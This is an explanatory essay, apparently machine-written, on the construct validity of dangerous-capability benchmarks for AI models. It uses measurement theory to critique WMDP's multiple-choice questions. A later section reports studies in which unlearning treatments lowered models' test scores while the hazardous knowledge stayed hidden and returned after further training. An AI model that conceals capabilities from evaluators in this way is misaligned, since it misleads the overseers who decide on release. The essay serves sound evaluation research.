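# Construct validity of benchmark scores in dangerous-capability evaluations

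## What a test score has to prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers and government institutes run these tests mainly for biological and chemical weapons, breaking into computer networks, and AI research that a system does unsupervised. Most of the systems they test are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, answer questions in words and, given the right software tools, can write and run code. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of questions a model got right. Companies consider that number when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Lawmakers have started to rely on such numbers too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks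 (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as indicators for classifying models by the systemic risk they pose.

A benchmark score matters as evidence of an underlying ability, which testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. Psychologists call something inferred in this way a construct. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. The real performance outside the test that the score should indicate is called the criterion. Insurers can compare driving-test results with later accident records, but no one can compare scores on a biology quiz with the results of a series of attempted weapons, so dangerous-capability evaluations lack a check that most tests have.

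### Knowing, doing and helping

For a harmless example, suppose a language model correctly answers 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions about repairing pipe organs. One reader concludes that the model knows a lot about organs. Another concludes that it could plan and carry out a repair by itself, correcting its own mistakes. A third concludes that any amateur could use the model to take an organ apart and get it working again. These conclusions are about different constructs (what a model knows, what it can do alone, and what it enables a person to do), and the score is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

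A multiple-choice score comes closest to measuring knowledge, but it doesn't fully establish even that. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first task will manage the second by elimination. The score is therefore evidence of recognition, and further evidence is needed to show recall.

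Doing a task alone requires applied skill, the ability to complete the work under realistic conditions, which includes noticing and fixing problems. Multiple-choice questions give no opportunity to do this. Performance also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model may therefore fail at a task when it can only read and write text, but succeed when it can also use a search engine and run code.

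Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources alone. It depends on the person and on those other resources as much as on the model. A model with perfect knowledge of organs gives little uplift to someone who already owns the repair manual, or to someone who cannot describe the fault well enough to get a useful reply. It may also fail to convey tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually gained by practice. A model with patchy knowledge could still help a great deal if it caught the one mistake that was stopping a beginner. Batalis notes that a model's success at finding errors that testers have inserted into published biology lab protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

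A narrow score is still useful, because it may support a modest claim even when it cannot support a grand one. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and compare two claims about it. The first is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which goes only a little beyond the evidence. The second is that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which goes much further. The further a claim goes beyond the test result, the more evidence it needs.

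### A network of predictions

A written driving-theory test raises the same difficulty. Such a test might have fifty multiple-choice questions on road signs, right of way and stopping distances, with a pass mark of 43. If a car-hire firm treated a pass as proof that a customer can drive, how could anyone show that the firm was right?

Intelligence testers once validated a test by choosing an outside criterion and computing how closely the scores followed it. A firm that tests drivers, for example, could compare their scores with accident claims. But accidents also depend on mileage, weather, luck and other people, so claims may be no better a measure of driving skill than the test. Cronbach and Meehl addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what test-makers should investigate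 before publishing a test. They argued that construct validity becomes the issue whenever testers accept no criterion or definite list of content as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl's remedy was a nomological network, a set of stated laws that connect the construct with other constructs and, at some points, with things that anyone can observe. The tester checks the predictions that follow from these laws. In their example, a questionnaire's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. The tester can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting them. Claiming that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure something else, such as academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness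 and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety reading. As that reading predicts, they show almost no relation to social class or vocational aims. This makes ambition an unlikely explanation, and it is as important to the argument as the positive correlations.

Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. Creativity would then account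 for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. They accepted this wide range as a start because they thought the job was to state a degree of validity, not to pronounce a test valid.

Evidence that a test is valid only convinces people who share the network behind it. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the first may see a study that persuades the second as evidence against the test. Readers may disagree in the same way about "able to help with a biological weapon", because one may have in mind a student with no training and another a well-funded laboratory. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the 1955 advice and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

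### Who or what is valid

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and to the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. He set out this view at length in 1989 and more briefly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* in 1995. So nobody can say whether the driving-theory test is valid until somebody says what a pass should show. A pass is good evidence that a candidate knows what a triangular sign means, but poor evidence that he can join a motorway in the rain.

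Messick added that scores depend on who is answering and in what setting, as well as on the questions. Decades of evidence about how an exam works with human candidates therefore do not automatically apply to a language model that takes the same exam, and someone has to show separately that the model's score means the same thing.

Michael Kane turned Messick's broad principle into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asks testers to write out every inference between the candidate's answers and the final decision, and to judge whether each is plausible. For the hire firm, the inferences are as follows.

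- Scoring: the marks correctly record which answers were right.
- Generalisation: a customer who got 45 on these fifty questions would do about as well on another fifty from the same syllabus.
- Extrapolation: someone who does well on such questions drives well.
- Decision: someone who drives this well should get the keys.

*Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the examining body Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes generalisation from extrapolation by their range. Generalisation covers only the tasks that the assessment could reasonably have included, while extrapolation extends to competence beyond them. The hire firm's case looks sound for generalisation but fails at extrapolation, and more careful marking would not fix that.

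Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" now refers to two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Shepard (2016) disagrees about use. She wants validation research to examine a test for its particular purposes, though she thinks Messick's four-cell table of meaning and use was a mistake because it encouraged readers to separate things that belong together. Here it seems wise to ask both what a score means and whether it supports a particular use, and to keep the two questions distinct, because a quiz could accurately measure a model's knowledge of chemistry and still be a bad basis for deciding whether to release the model.

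In 2004, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden raised a more radical objection in *The concept of validity*. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, since heat exists and makes the mercury rise. The driving-theory test fails as a measure of driving skill, because a learner who spends the summer practising hill starts becomes a better driver but scores no higher. Scores and skill might still correlate fairly well, since people who study hard for the test also tend to practise, which is why Borsboom and his colleagues don't accept correlation as enough to establish validity.

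Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the causal account demands too much when applied to AI systems. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things, such as addition or references to Paris, and much less for abilities as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also finds Messick and Kane of limited help, because they explain how to defend an inference about a construct but not how to work out what the construct is. He therefore recommends going back to Cronbach and Meehl and drawing up the nomological network before writing any test items. AI researchers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same model, which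 gives them an advantage here over psychologists, who can seldom get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

Freiesleben's proposal leaves open which network to use. He would start from established theories of human abilities, but concedes that the structure may differ in language models. Uplift is also a problem for the causal account, because it arises between a model and a person and is not obviously an attribute of either. The causal condition is still a good practical check, whatever one thinks of the metaphysics. The check is whether a model's score would go up if the model became better at the real task and nothing else changed.

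### Two ways to go wrong

Messick names two major threats to construct validity. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The theory test, for example, doesn't assess steering, using mirrors, judging gaps in traffic or reacting to a child who runs into the road. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Somebody who has driven tractors for ten years but reads poorly will score too low, while somebody who has memorised the published question bank, or noticed that the longest answer is usually right, will score too high.

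Messick uses the term construct-irrelevant easiness for cases where something outside the construct raises a score. His examples are a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils already know and a sight-reading exercise on a piece that the performer has practised. The equivalent problem for language models is contamination, where test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Irrelevant difficulty is just as common. For example, a model may give the right answer but lose the mark because its reply is not in the format that the scoring program requires. According to Messick, both threats operate in every assessment, so the errors can partly cancel and leave a score that looks reasonable even though both have distorted it. Which threat matters more depends on the conclusion being drawn, and irrelevant difficulty is the main concern when a developer takes a low score as a sign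 that a capability is absent.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people argue about it. Reading ability is irrelevant to a measure of vehicle control but relevant to a measure of safe driving on public roads, where drivers have to read signs. Irrelevant factors can affect scores on realistic tests too. Messick warns that lifelike simulations contain many contextual clues, and a candidate may respond to one that the real situation would not supply.

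### Six kinds of evidence

Messick distinguished six aspects of construct validity to guard against these threats. He intended them as sources of evidence about a single claim, in this case the hire firm's claim that a pass shows driving skill, and not as separate validities from which a tester could pick the most convenient.

The content aspect concerns what the test covers. A panel of instructors could establish relevance by confirming that all fifty questions are about driving. Showing that the questions are representative of driving is harder. If twelve questions deal with parking restrictions and one with overtaking, the test reflects what is easy to write questions about. Messick recommends studying both what people in the job do and what distinguishes experts from others, because the two can point to different tasks.

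The substantive aspect of construct validity requires evidence that candidates really use the mental processes the tester has in mind. Two candidates on a driving theory test may tick the same box for different reasons. One may have pictured the junction and worked out who would reach it first, while the other remembered that the answer to the picture with the red car is C. Psychologists look for such evidence by tracking people's eye movements, timing their responses or asking them to think aloud. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching people work, and gave the example of a mathematics test on which many errors turn out to come from misreading the question. With a language model, testers can read the text it produces before its answer, but they cannot assume that this text faithfully describes how it reached the answer.

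The structural aspect concerns how marks add up. Under a pass mark of 43 out of 50, a candidate can get all seven questions on braking wrong and still pass. Adding up marks makes sense if strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but on the road, knowing the parking rules does not make up for ignorance of braking. Messick found the same flaw in a discussion of an algebra placement test, where marks for some skills could hide the absence of others in the total score. The same problem arises in any long task that fails when a single step fails. The average score on questions about the steps can be high even when the chance of finishing the task is close to zero.

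Generalisability is the extent to which a score keeps its meaning across different questions, days, markers and groups of people. Messick describes a conflict that every designer of practical tests faces. Realistic tasks take a long time, so a tester with a fixed budget can examine a few closely or many superficially. The written driving test covers fifty topics in under an hour, whereas an hour on the road covers one route in one kind of weather. The most severe change of group is from humans to machines. Among people, passing the theory test goes along with some ability to drive, since most candidates are taking lessons at the same time, but a language model could score 50 out of 50 without ever having had a lesson or being physically able to drive.

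The external aspect concerns how scores relate to other measures. If a written driving test measured driving skill, its scores would correlate with an examiner's ratings on the road and much less with scores on a vocabulary test. Messick calls the first convergent evidence and the second discriminant evidence. For hazard benchmarks, the obvious rival explanation is general ability, and separating it from hazardous capability takes statistical tests. The external aspect also includes criterion measures, but no one can stage the criterion for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Messick allows that criterion studies are sometimes impossible and that other evidence may then count for more, provided that somebody makes a compelling argument from it. Testers who cannot check the criterion therefore need better evidence on the other aspects than testers who can.

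Finally, using a test has consequences. The hire firm turns away good drivers who read badly and rents cars to bad drivers with good memories. In Messick's view, harmful results do not by themselves make the use of a test invalid, but they count against it when they come from under-representation or irrelevant variance, as both of these do. A developer that relies on a poor hazard test may make similar errors, restricting a model that would not have helped anyone do harm or releasing one that would.

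### Miller's four levels

Messick's aspects help a reader question a test, but they do not give a quick way to say how far the test is from practice. Medical schools have one from the American medical educator George Miller, who in 1990 arranged assessments of doctors on four levels, which teachers usually draw as a pyramid. The levels test whether a doctor "knows" the facts, "knows how" to apply them to a problem on paper, "shows how" under observation, and "does" so in ordinary work when no examiner is present.

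| Level | Medical student | Driver | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Recalls the symptoms of an illness | Picks the meaning of a road sign | Answers a recall-style test, by recognising or retrieving stated facts |
| Knows how | Reaches a diagnosis from a written case | Explains how to take an icy bend | Solves a described problem in words |
| Shows how | Examines an actor who plays a patient | Drives with an examiner in the car | Completes a task in a simulated setting |
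| Does | Treats patients week after week | Drives to work all winter | Does the work, or helps someone do it, outside any test |

On this scale, the hire firm has a result from the bottom level and wants to draw a conclusion about the top one. Many disputes about AI evaluations involve the same kind of gap, and the scale makes it easy to see. However, the scale fits AI systems badly in several respects.

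Miller was writing about people learning a profession, whose abilities at the different levels usually develop together. A student who can recite the symptoms has normally spent time on a ward as well, so a teacher can infer a little about the student's other abilities from the examination result. A language model learns its facts from text alone, and its knowledge may far exceed its practical skill. On some computing tasks, its skill could instead exceed its knowledge, because a system that can try a hundred variations may succeed at a task it would answer questions about poorly.

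The scale also assumes one actor. When a model advises a person, the person is the one who "does", and the scale has no level for advising well. A model that has only shown it "knows" might supply what an experienced practitioner lacks but be of no use to a beginner. A model also has no ordinary working life in which it could be observed, as a doctor does, because its prompts and tools depend on whoever is using it. The same model can reach "knows how" in a chat window and "shows how" when testers connect it to a simulated network. Miller's levels are therefore more useful for sorting tests than for ranking models.

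### What 445 benchmarks look like

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how much of this advice AI researchers follow. The review began with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened these for relevance and reduced them to 522. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, was 84% on a sample of 50 articles that people had also labelled. Twenty-nine reviewers with expertise in the two fields read the remaining articles, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

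Some of the reviewers' judgements were difficult. For 46 articles that two people reviewed, average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The percentages that follow are therefore approximate, despite their decimals.

Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of the definitions concerned concepts that experts dispute, such as harmlessness, so a definition did not always make clear what was being measured. The review also records how researchers chose their tasks, which is not quite the same as whether they justified the choice. Researchers used only readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and did so in part in another 27.0%. In 17.1%, they made at least some use of random sampling from a defined range of tasks, the method that best supports generalisation. Fewer than one benchmark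 in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or applied statistical tests when comparing results, and without these a reader cannot tell whether one model's two-point lead over another is more than noise.

About half the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer (31.2%) drew a comparison with a more realistic setting, and the detailed coding makes that figure less impressive. In 119 entries, the reviewers recorded that the benchmark was itself realistic, while in only 23 had the researchers compared its results with results from a setting closer to real use. That comparison is the closest most benchmarks could come to a check against a criterion.

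Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, most of which would have been familiar to Messick:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Questions from a calculator-free examination contain numbers that someone picked for easy arithmetic, so they predict little about harder sums.
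4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions back from publication.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors, and find out whether they come from the intended ability or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the phenomenon.

They cite a dangerous-capability study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), as a good example of defining the phenomenon and analysing errors. By repeating trials, Phuong and colleagues found that their models' best results came from answers the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks, but a single attempt would probably have failed. An average score would have hidden this, and for a dangerous task it matters a good deal whether a patient user can keep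 trying.

One such study does not show that the field as a whole does better than the 445 in the review. The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal review, as developers often do with hazard tests, so its percentages do not describe those tests directly. Its worked example applies to hazard tests more easily. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, though they note that contamination has probably raised scores over the years. They are more doubtful when people cite the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

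## WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, raises the same difficulty as GSM8K, with more at stake. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because its questions cover facts close to dangerous knowledge, and a model's score should indicate how much of the dangerous knowledge it has.

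The questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions an attacker might need answered, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers looked for facts that were a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge. If the hazardous knowledge were a secret liqueur recipe, a precursor question might be about distilling, a neighbour question about a similar liqueur whose recipe is public, and a component question about one of the herbs. Experts removed questions that seemed too sensitive to publish, and lawyers advised on American export controls.

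Li and colleagues also wanted researchers to use the benchmark to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. They therefore focused on knowledge useful for attack, since removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, would make a model less useful to honest people.

WMDP's developers write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. A model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They therefore offer the test for rule-out (concluding from a low score that a capability is absent) and not for rule-in (concluding from a high score that it is present).

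GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, correctly answered 82.2% of the biology questions, 55.3% of the computer security questions and 64.7% of the chemistry questions. Models did not write out any reasoning. For each question, the testers took the letter from A to D that the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

### Validation on withheld questions

The main evidence that WMDP is a proxy for especially hazardous knowledge comes from 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small openly available model, on these questions and the published ones, before and after applying their own unlearning method. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar before unlearning and fell to similar levels afterward. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

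In Kane's terms, this comparison supports generalisation, meaning that a score on the published questions carries over to other questions that the same project produced in the same format. It provides no evidence about extrapolation, because nobody tried to do anything with the answers. Yet Li and colleagues also cite it as showing that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use, a claim that goes well beyond what the comparison supports.

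The comparison is also weak evidence because it involves only one model, before and after treatment, and with 122 questions the margin of error on each private score is plus or minus eight or nine percentage points. It also does not show that the two sets of questions share a focus on hazardous knowledge rather than just biology. The same treatment cut Zephyr-7B's score on the virology section of MMLU, a general examination in 57 subjects, from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is close to chance, so an ordinary virology quiz would probably have passed the same validation. The four untreated models also rank in the same order on WMDP's biology questions as on MMLU as a whole.

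### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing should still get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and examiners have a standard correction for this. Let *s* be the score, *k* the number of options and *p* the share of questions whose answers the model really knows. If it guesses blindly on the rest, then

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

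For a score of 85% with four options, *p* = (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.80, so the model answers 80% of the questions correctly without guessing. GPT-4's three scores become 76%, 40% and 53%. The correction lowers low scores more than high ones, but it never changes how models rank, because it rescales every score in the same way.

The derivation assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but test-takers often have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time when it doesn't know the answer. Then 0.85 = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so the same score of 85% means that it knows only 70% of the answers. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, traces the problem of informed guessing to 1980s research on students. Students with partial knowledge pick the odd one out or look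 for another pattern in the options.

Cues in the wording can help even someone who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a baking quiz asks why a loaf collapsed, and the options are "old flour", "a cold tin", "too little salt" and "the dough had risen for so long that its gluten could no longer hold the gas". People who have never baked will choose the last one because it is long and precise. The quiz writer needed the extra detail to make the right answer exactly true, but could leave the wrong answers short.

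### Answers without questions

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option, as in the baking example, gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. If 46% replaces 25% in the formula, a score of 85% corresponds to knowing 72% of the answers, assuming the trick works equally well on the questions that a model cannot answer.

They then gave three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) the four options for each question without the question itself. The models chose the correct option for 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the questions. All three were right on 405 questions, or 31.81% of the biology set, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the published answers, because its training data reportedly stops in December 2023, three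 months before WMDP came out.

O'Brien and colleagues set those 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. They also made a fill-in version, which shows the model only the question. The testers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because it leaves out 197 that make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of the following is best. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven small models they compared.

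| Model | All biology questions | The 405 set aside | Robust subset | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 | 36.34 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04 | 79.51 | 52.42 | 36.15 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32 | 86.67 | 58.29 | 42.94 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60 | 87.16 | 61.41 | 49.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43 | 89.14 | 64.63 | 46.28 |

Every model does much worse on the robust subset than on the full set, and worse still on the fill-in version. The format also affects how the models compare. Gemma-3 4B leads the researchers' own model by eight points on the full set but is level with it on the fill-in version. Llama 3.1 drops from first place to second.

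Models can also answer correctly without the question through legitimate reasoning. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the can because it is the only drink, or it may notice that the other three don't break down in nature and guess that the question is about recycling. The toolkit therefore also has models guess the missing question, and marks an item as faulty only if they choose the right option but guess the question wrong. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also warns against treating success on the options alone as proof of a flaw, and shows that item-writers can repair some real flaws. In one case, the right answer was a different kind of thing from the other options. Once all the options were of the same kind, models could no longer find the answer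 without the question.

Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some of the 405 questions do test knowledge of biology. Besides the model in the table, they trained others from scratch on text from which they had filtered out documents on biology with possible harmful uses. On the 405 questions, the most strictly filtered model scored 49.14% and the unfiltered one 73.33%, a gap of 24 points, compared with fewer than nine on the robust subset. If the cues were only length and style, filtering should have made little difference on the 405 questions. Models probably answer without seeing the question partly by recognizing which option is a true statement about biology, so the robust subset may have lost some good questions along with the bad.

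The strictly filtered model also gives an idea of how a model without the relevant knowledge scores. It got 39.91% on the full biology set. Some of that may come from knowledge the filter missed, but the model scored close to chance on the fill-in version, so 40% looks like a more realistic floor for the multiple-choice test than the 25% in the textbook correction.

### Recognition and free recall

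The fill-in version still doesn't test free recall, because the model chooses among four answers that someone else wrote. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models to write their own answers. A second model, given the correct answer, judged whether each reply matched it in meaning. To check this procedure, they graded by hand 800 replies from four leading models to questions from two difficult general examinations, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only questions that two people judged specific enough to have one right answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The second model agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

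Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions fell by over 20% when models had to answer without the options, and the best models scored 60%. The ranking of models changed too, and some whose reputation rested on multiple-choice results fell a long way. Chandak and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%. WMDP's weakness is therefore common in multiple-choice tests, and the fall on GPQA-Diamond gives only a rough idea of how WMDP scores would change if models had to write their own answers.

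They also tested the formats on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with true correctness and 0 is chance, written answers scored 0.97 or better, multiple choice scored 0.26, and fill-in scoring scored 0.07. In most of the multiple-choice errors (85%), a model got credit for an answer it could not produce by itself. The fill-in result is a reason for caution about the last column of the table above, because Llama 3.1's fall from 72% to 46% may be partly due to the scoring method. However, fill-in scoring allows no working, which these problems require, so it may do better on plain facts.

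Multiple-choice questions are often hard to convert to free-response ones because they rely on the options to show what sort of answer the examiner wants. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they removed the ambiguous ones. Even a perfect conversion of WMDP would only replace recognition with recall, and both belong to "knows", the lowest level of Miller's scale.

### What the questions leave out

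Cues and recognition produce what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. His other threat, construct under-representation, is the larger problem for WMDP if the construct is the ability to help someone cause harm. Li and colleagues concede that the test leaves out putting steps in order. Someone can know a fact about every stage of a process and still not know which stages depend on others. The test also leaves out diagnosis. Someone whose procedure has failed must consider many possible causes with incomplete information, while a WMDP question lists four answers, one of which is correct. Finally, the test leaves out carrying out the steps and dealing with what goes wrong.

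Li and colleagues say that their biology questions include some tacit knowledge, such as what a person needs to troubleshoot an experiment. A multiple-choice question can only cover the part of that knowledge that someone has put into words, and it tests whether a model recognises those words. The questions also cover topics unevenly. Only 20 of the 1,987 computer-security questions deal with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, and 127 of the 408 chemistry questions are general knowledge. Some of the imbalance is deliberate, because Li and colleagues gave extra weight to stages of a cyberattack where they expected AI to help most. A single average therefore reflects their forecast of where the danger lies as well as the model's knowledge.

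On WMDP, both of Messick's threats to validity make a high score weaker evidence of danger, although he expected the two to cancel each other out at times. The cues raise the score above the model's knowledge, and because of the omissions, even a model with real knowledge may be of no practical help.

### The case for a proxy

A common objection to the test is that would-be attackers are held back by a lack of materials and equipment, not knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may reduce these obstacles, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats increases the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. They could add that knowledge is a necessary part of the capability, and that a proxy lets researchers measure it without publishing instructions for an attack.

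The argument for publication is strong, because O'Brien and colleagues could find the faults in WMDP's biology questions by reading them, which no outsider can do with a private test. But publication also limits what a test can safely ask. Li and colleagues deliberately chose areas of biology where disclosure was unlikely to add much risk, and they say that much of the material on building an agent is easy for a low-skilled person to find online. A model that knows this material gives that person little more than a search engine would. Correct answers are informative only if models that give them also tend to have more dangerous knowledge, and the evidence for that is the comparison on 122 questions.

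The necessary knowledge must be available to whoever is doing the work, but the model need not have memorised it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested their filtered models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A low WMDP score therefore does not show that a model would be useless to someone who can supply it with documents. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the documents can also read them, so the model may not add much uplift.

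WMDP scores are most useful for comparing versions of one model, such as those trained with and without data filtering. Cues to the correct answer affect both versions, so the difference in scores is more trustworthy than either score. The scores are much less suited to measuring how dangerous a model is.

### Training a model to fail

A low score can rule out a capability only if it comes from ignorance. WMDP is also used as a target for unlearning, which can lower scores in another way. The method that Li and colleagues tested trains a model so that hazardous text produces large, meaningless internal values that its later stages cannot use. The training also keeps the model's internal values close to the original on ordinary text. With Yi-34B, a larger open model, this cut the biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

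Li and colleagues found some evidence that the treatment had removed the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the treated models' internal calculations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But the treatment altered just three of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and they suspected that it might hide knowledge more than remove it. When they treated another model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it further on texts about computer security, its WMDP score in that subject recovered. They consider this outside the threat they were addressing, since a company that runs its own model can apply the treatment after all other training. That safeguard doesn't work for models that anyone can download and modify.

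If a model's score recovers after training on relevant texts, the model may have relearned the subject or may never have lost it. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues removes most of this ambiguity. They took models that had undergone circuit breaking, another treatment that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, and trained them further on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The models' scores on hazardous biology soon rose again, so they must have had the knowledge throughout. The filtered models, which had seen little of the material, did not improve under the same training. They also held up well against much more intensive attempts to teach them the subject, with up to 10,000 rounds of training on relevant papers.

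Before this extra training, circuit breaking had produced slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering had. Anyone who judged by the test alone would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models retained less hazardous knowledge. This can happen whenever training aims to lower a score, because such training rewards any change that stops the model from giving the right answer, and blocking access to knowledge may take much smaller changes than erasing it.

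A model could also score low because it is unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 such questions, after removing any that contained relevant biology. Both models improved by about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's low score.

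### Current use

Developers still use WMDP. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6, published in August 2026, has a section on the test, which xAI labels as a measure of dual-use knowledge. But high biology scores no longer distinguish the most advanced systems. In 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 72.43%, within ten points of GPT-4's result from the year before. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares developers' tests for biological risk and describes WMDP's questions as textbook-like. It rates WMDP as substantially less informative than the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions target tacit knowledge.

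## Laboratory troubleshooting tests, from ProtocolQA to the Virology Capabilities Test

Test-writers who wanted questions that a model could not answer by recall have concentrated on troubleshooting, which means diagnosing and fixing failed experiments. WMDP leaves troubleshooting out. In Miller's terms, these questions test "knows how", because they involve no hands-on laboratory work.

### Planted errors

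ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests that Laurent and colleagues published in 2024 to measure how useful AI systems could be as biology research assistants. Other parts cover scientific literature, figures and DNA sequences. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), ProtocolQA uses published protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, with individual steps altered or left out. Each question describes what happens when someone follows the faulty version, and the model must choose the correction from a list.

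For example, suppose a jam recipe tells the cook to add lemon juice, which helps jam to set. The question-writer deletes that line, reports that the jam stayed runny, and offers four remedies, one of which is lemon juice. To answer, a model has to read the recipe, notice that the acid is missing and connect this with the runny jam, which is more than WMDP requires.

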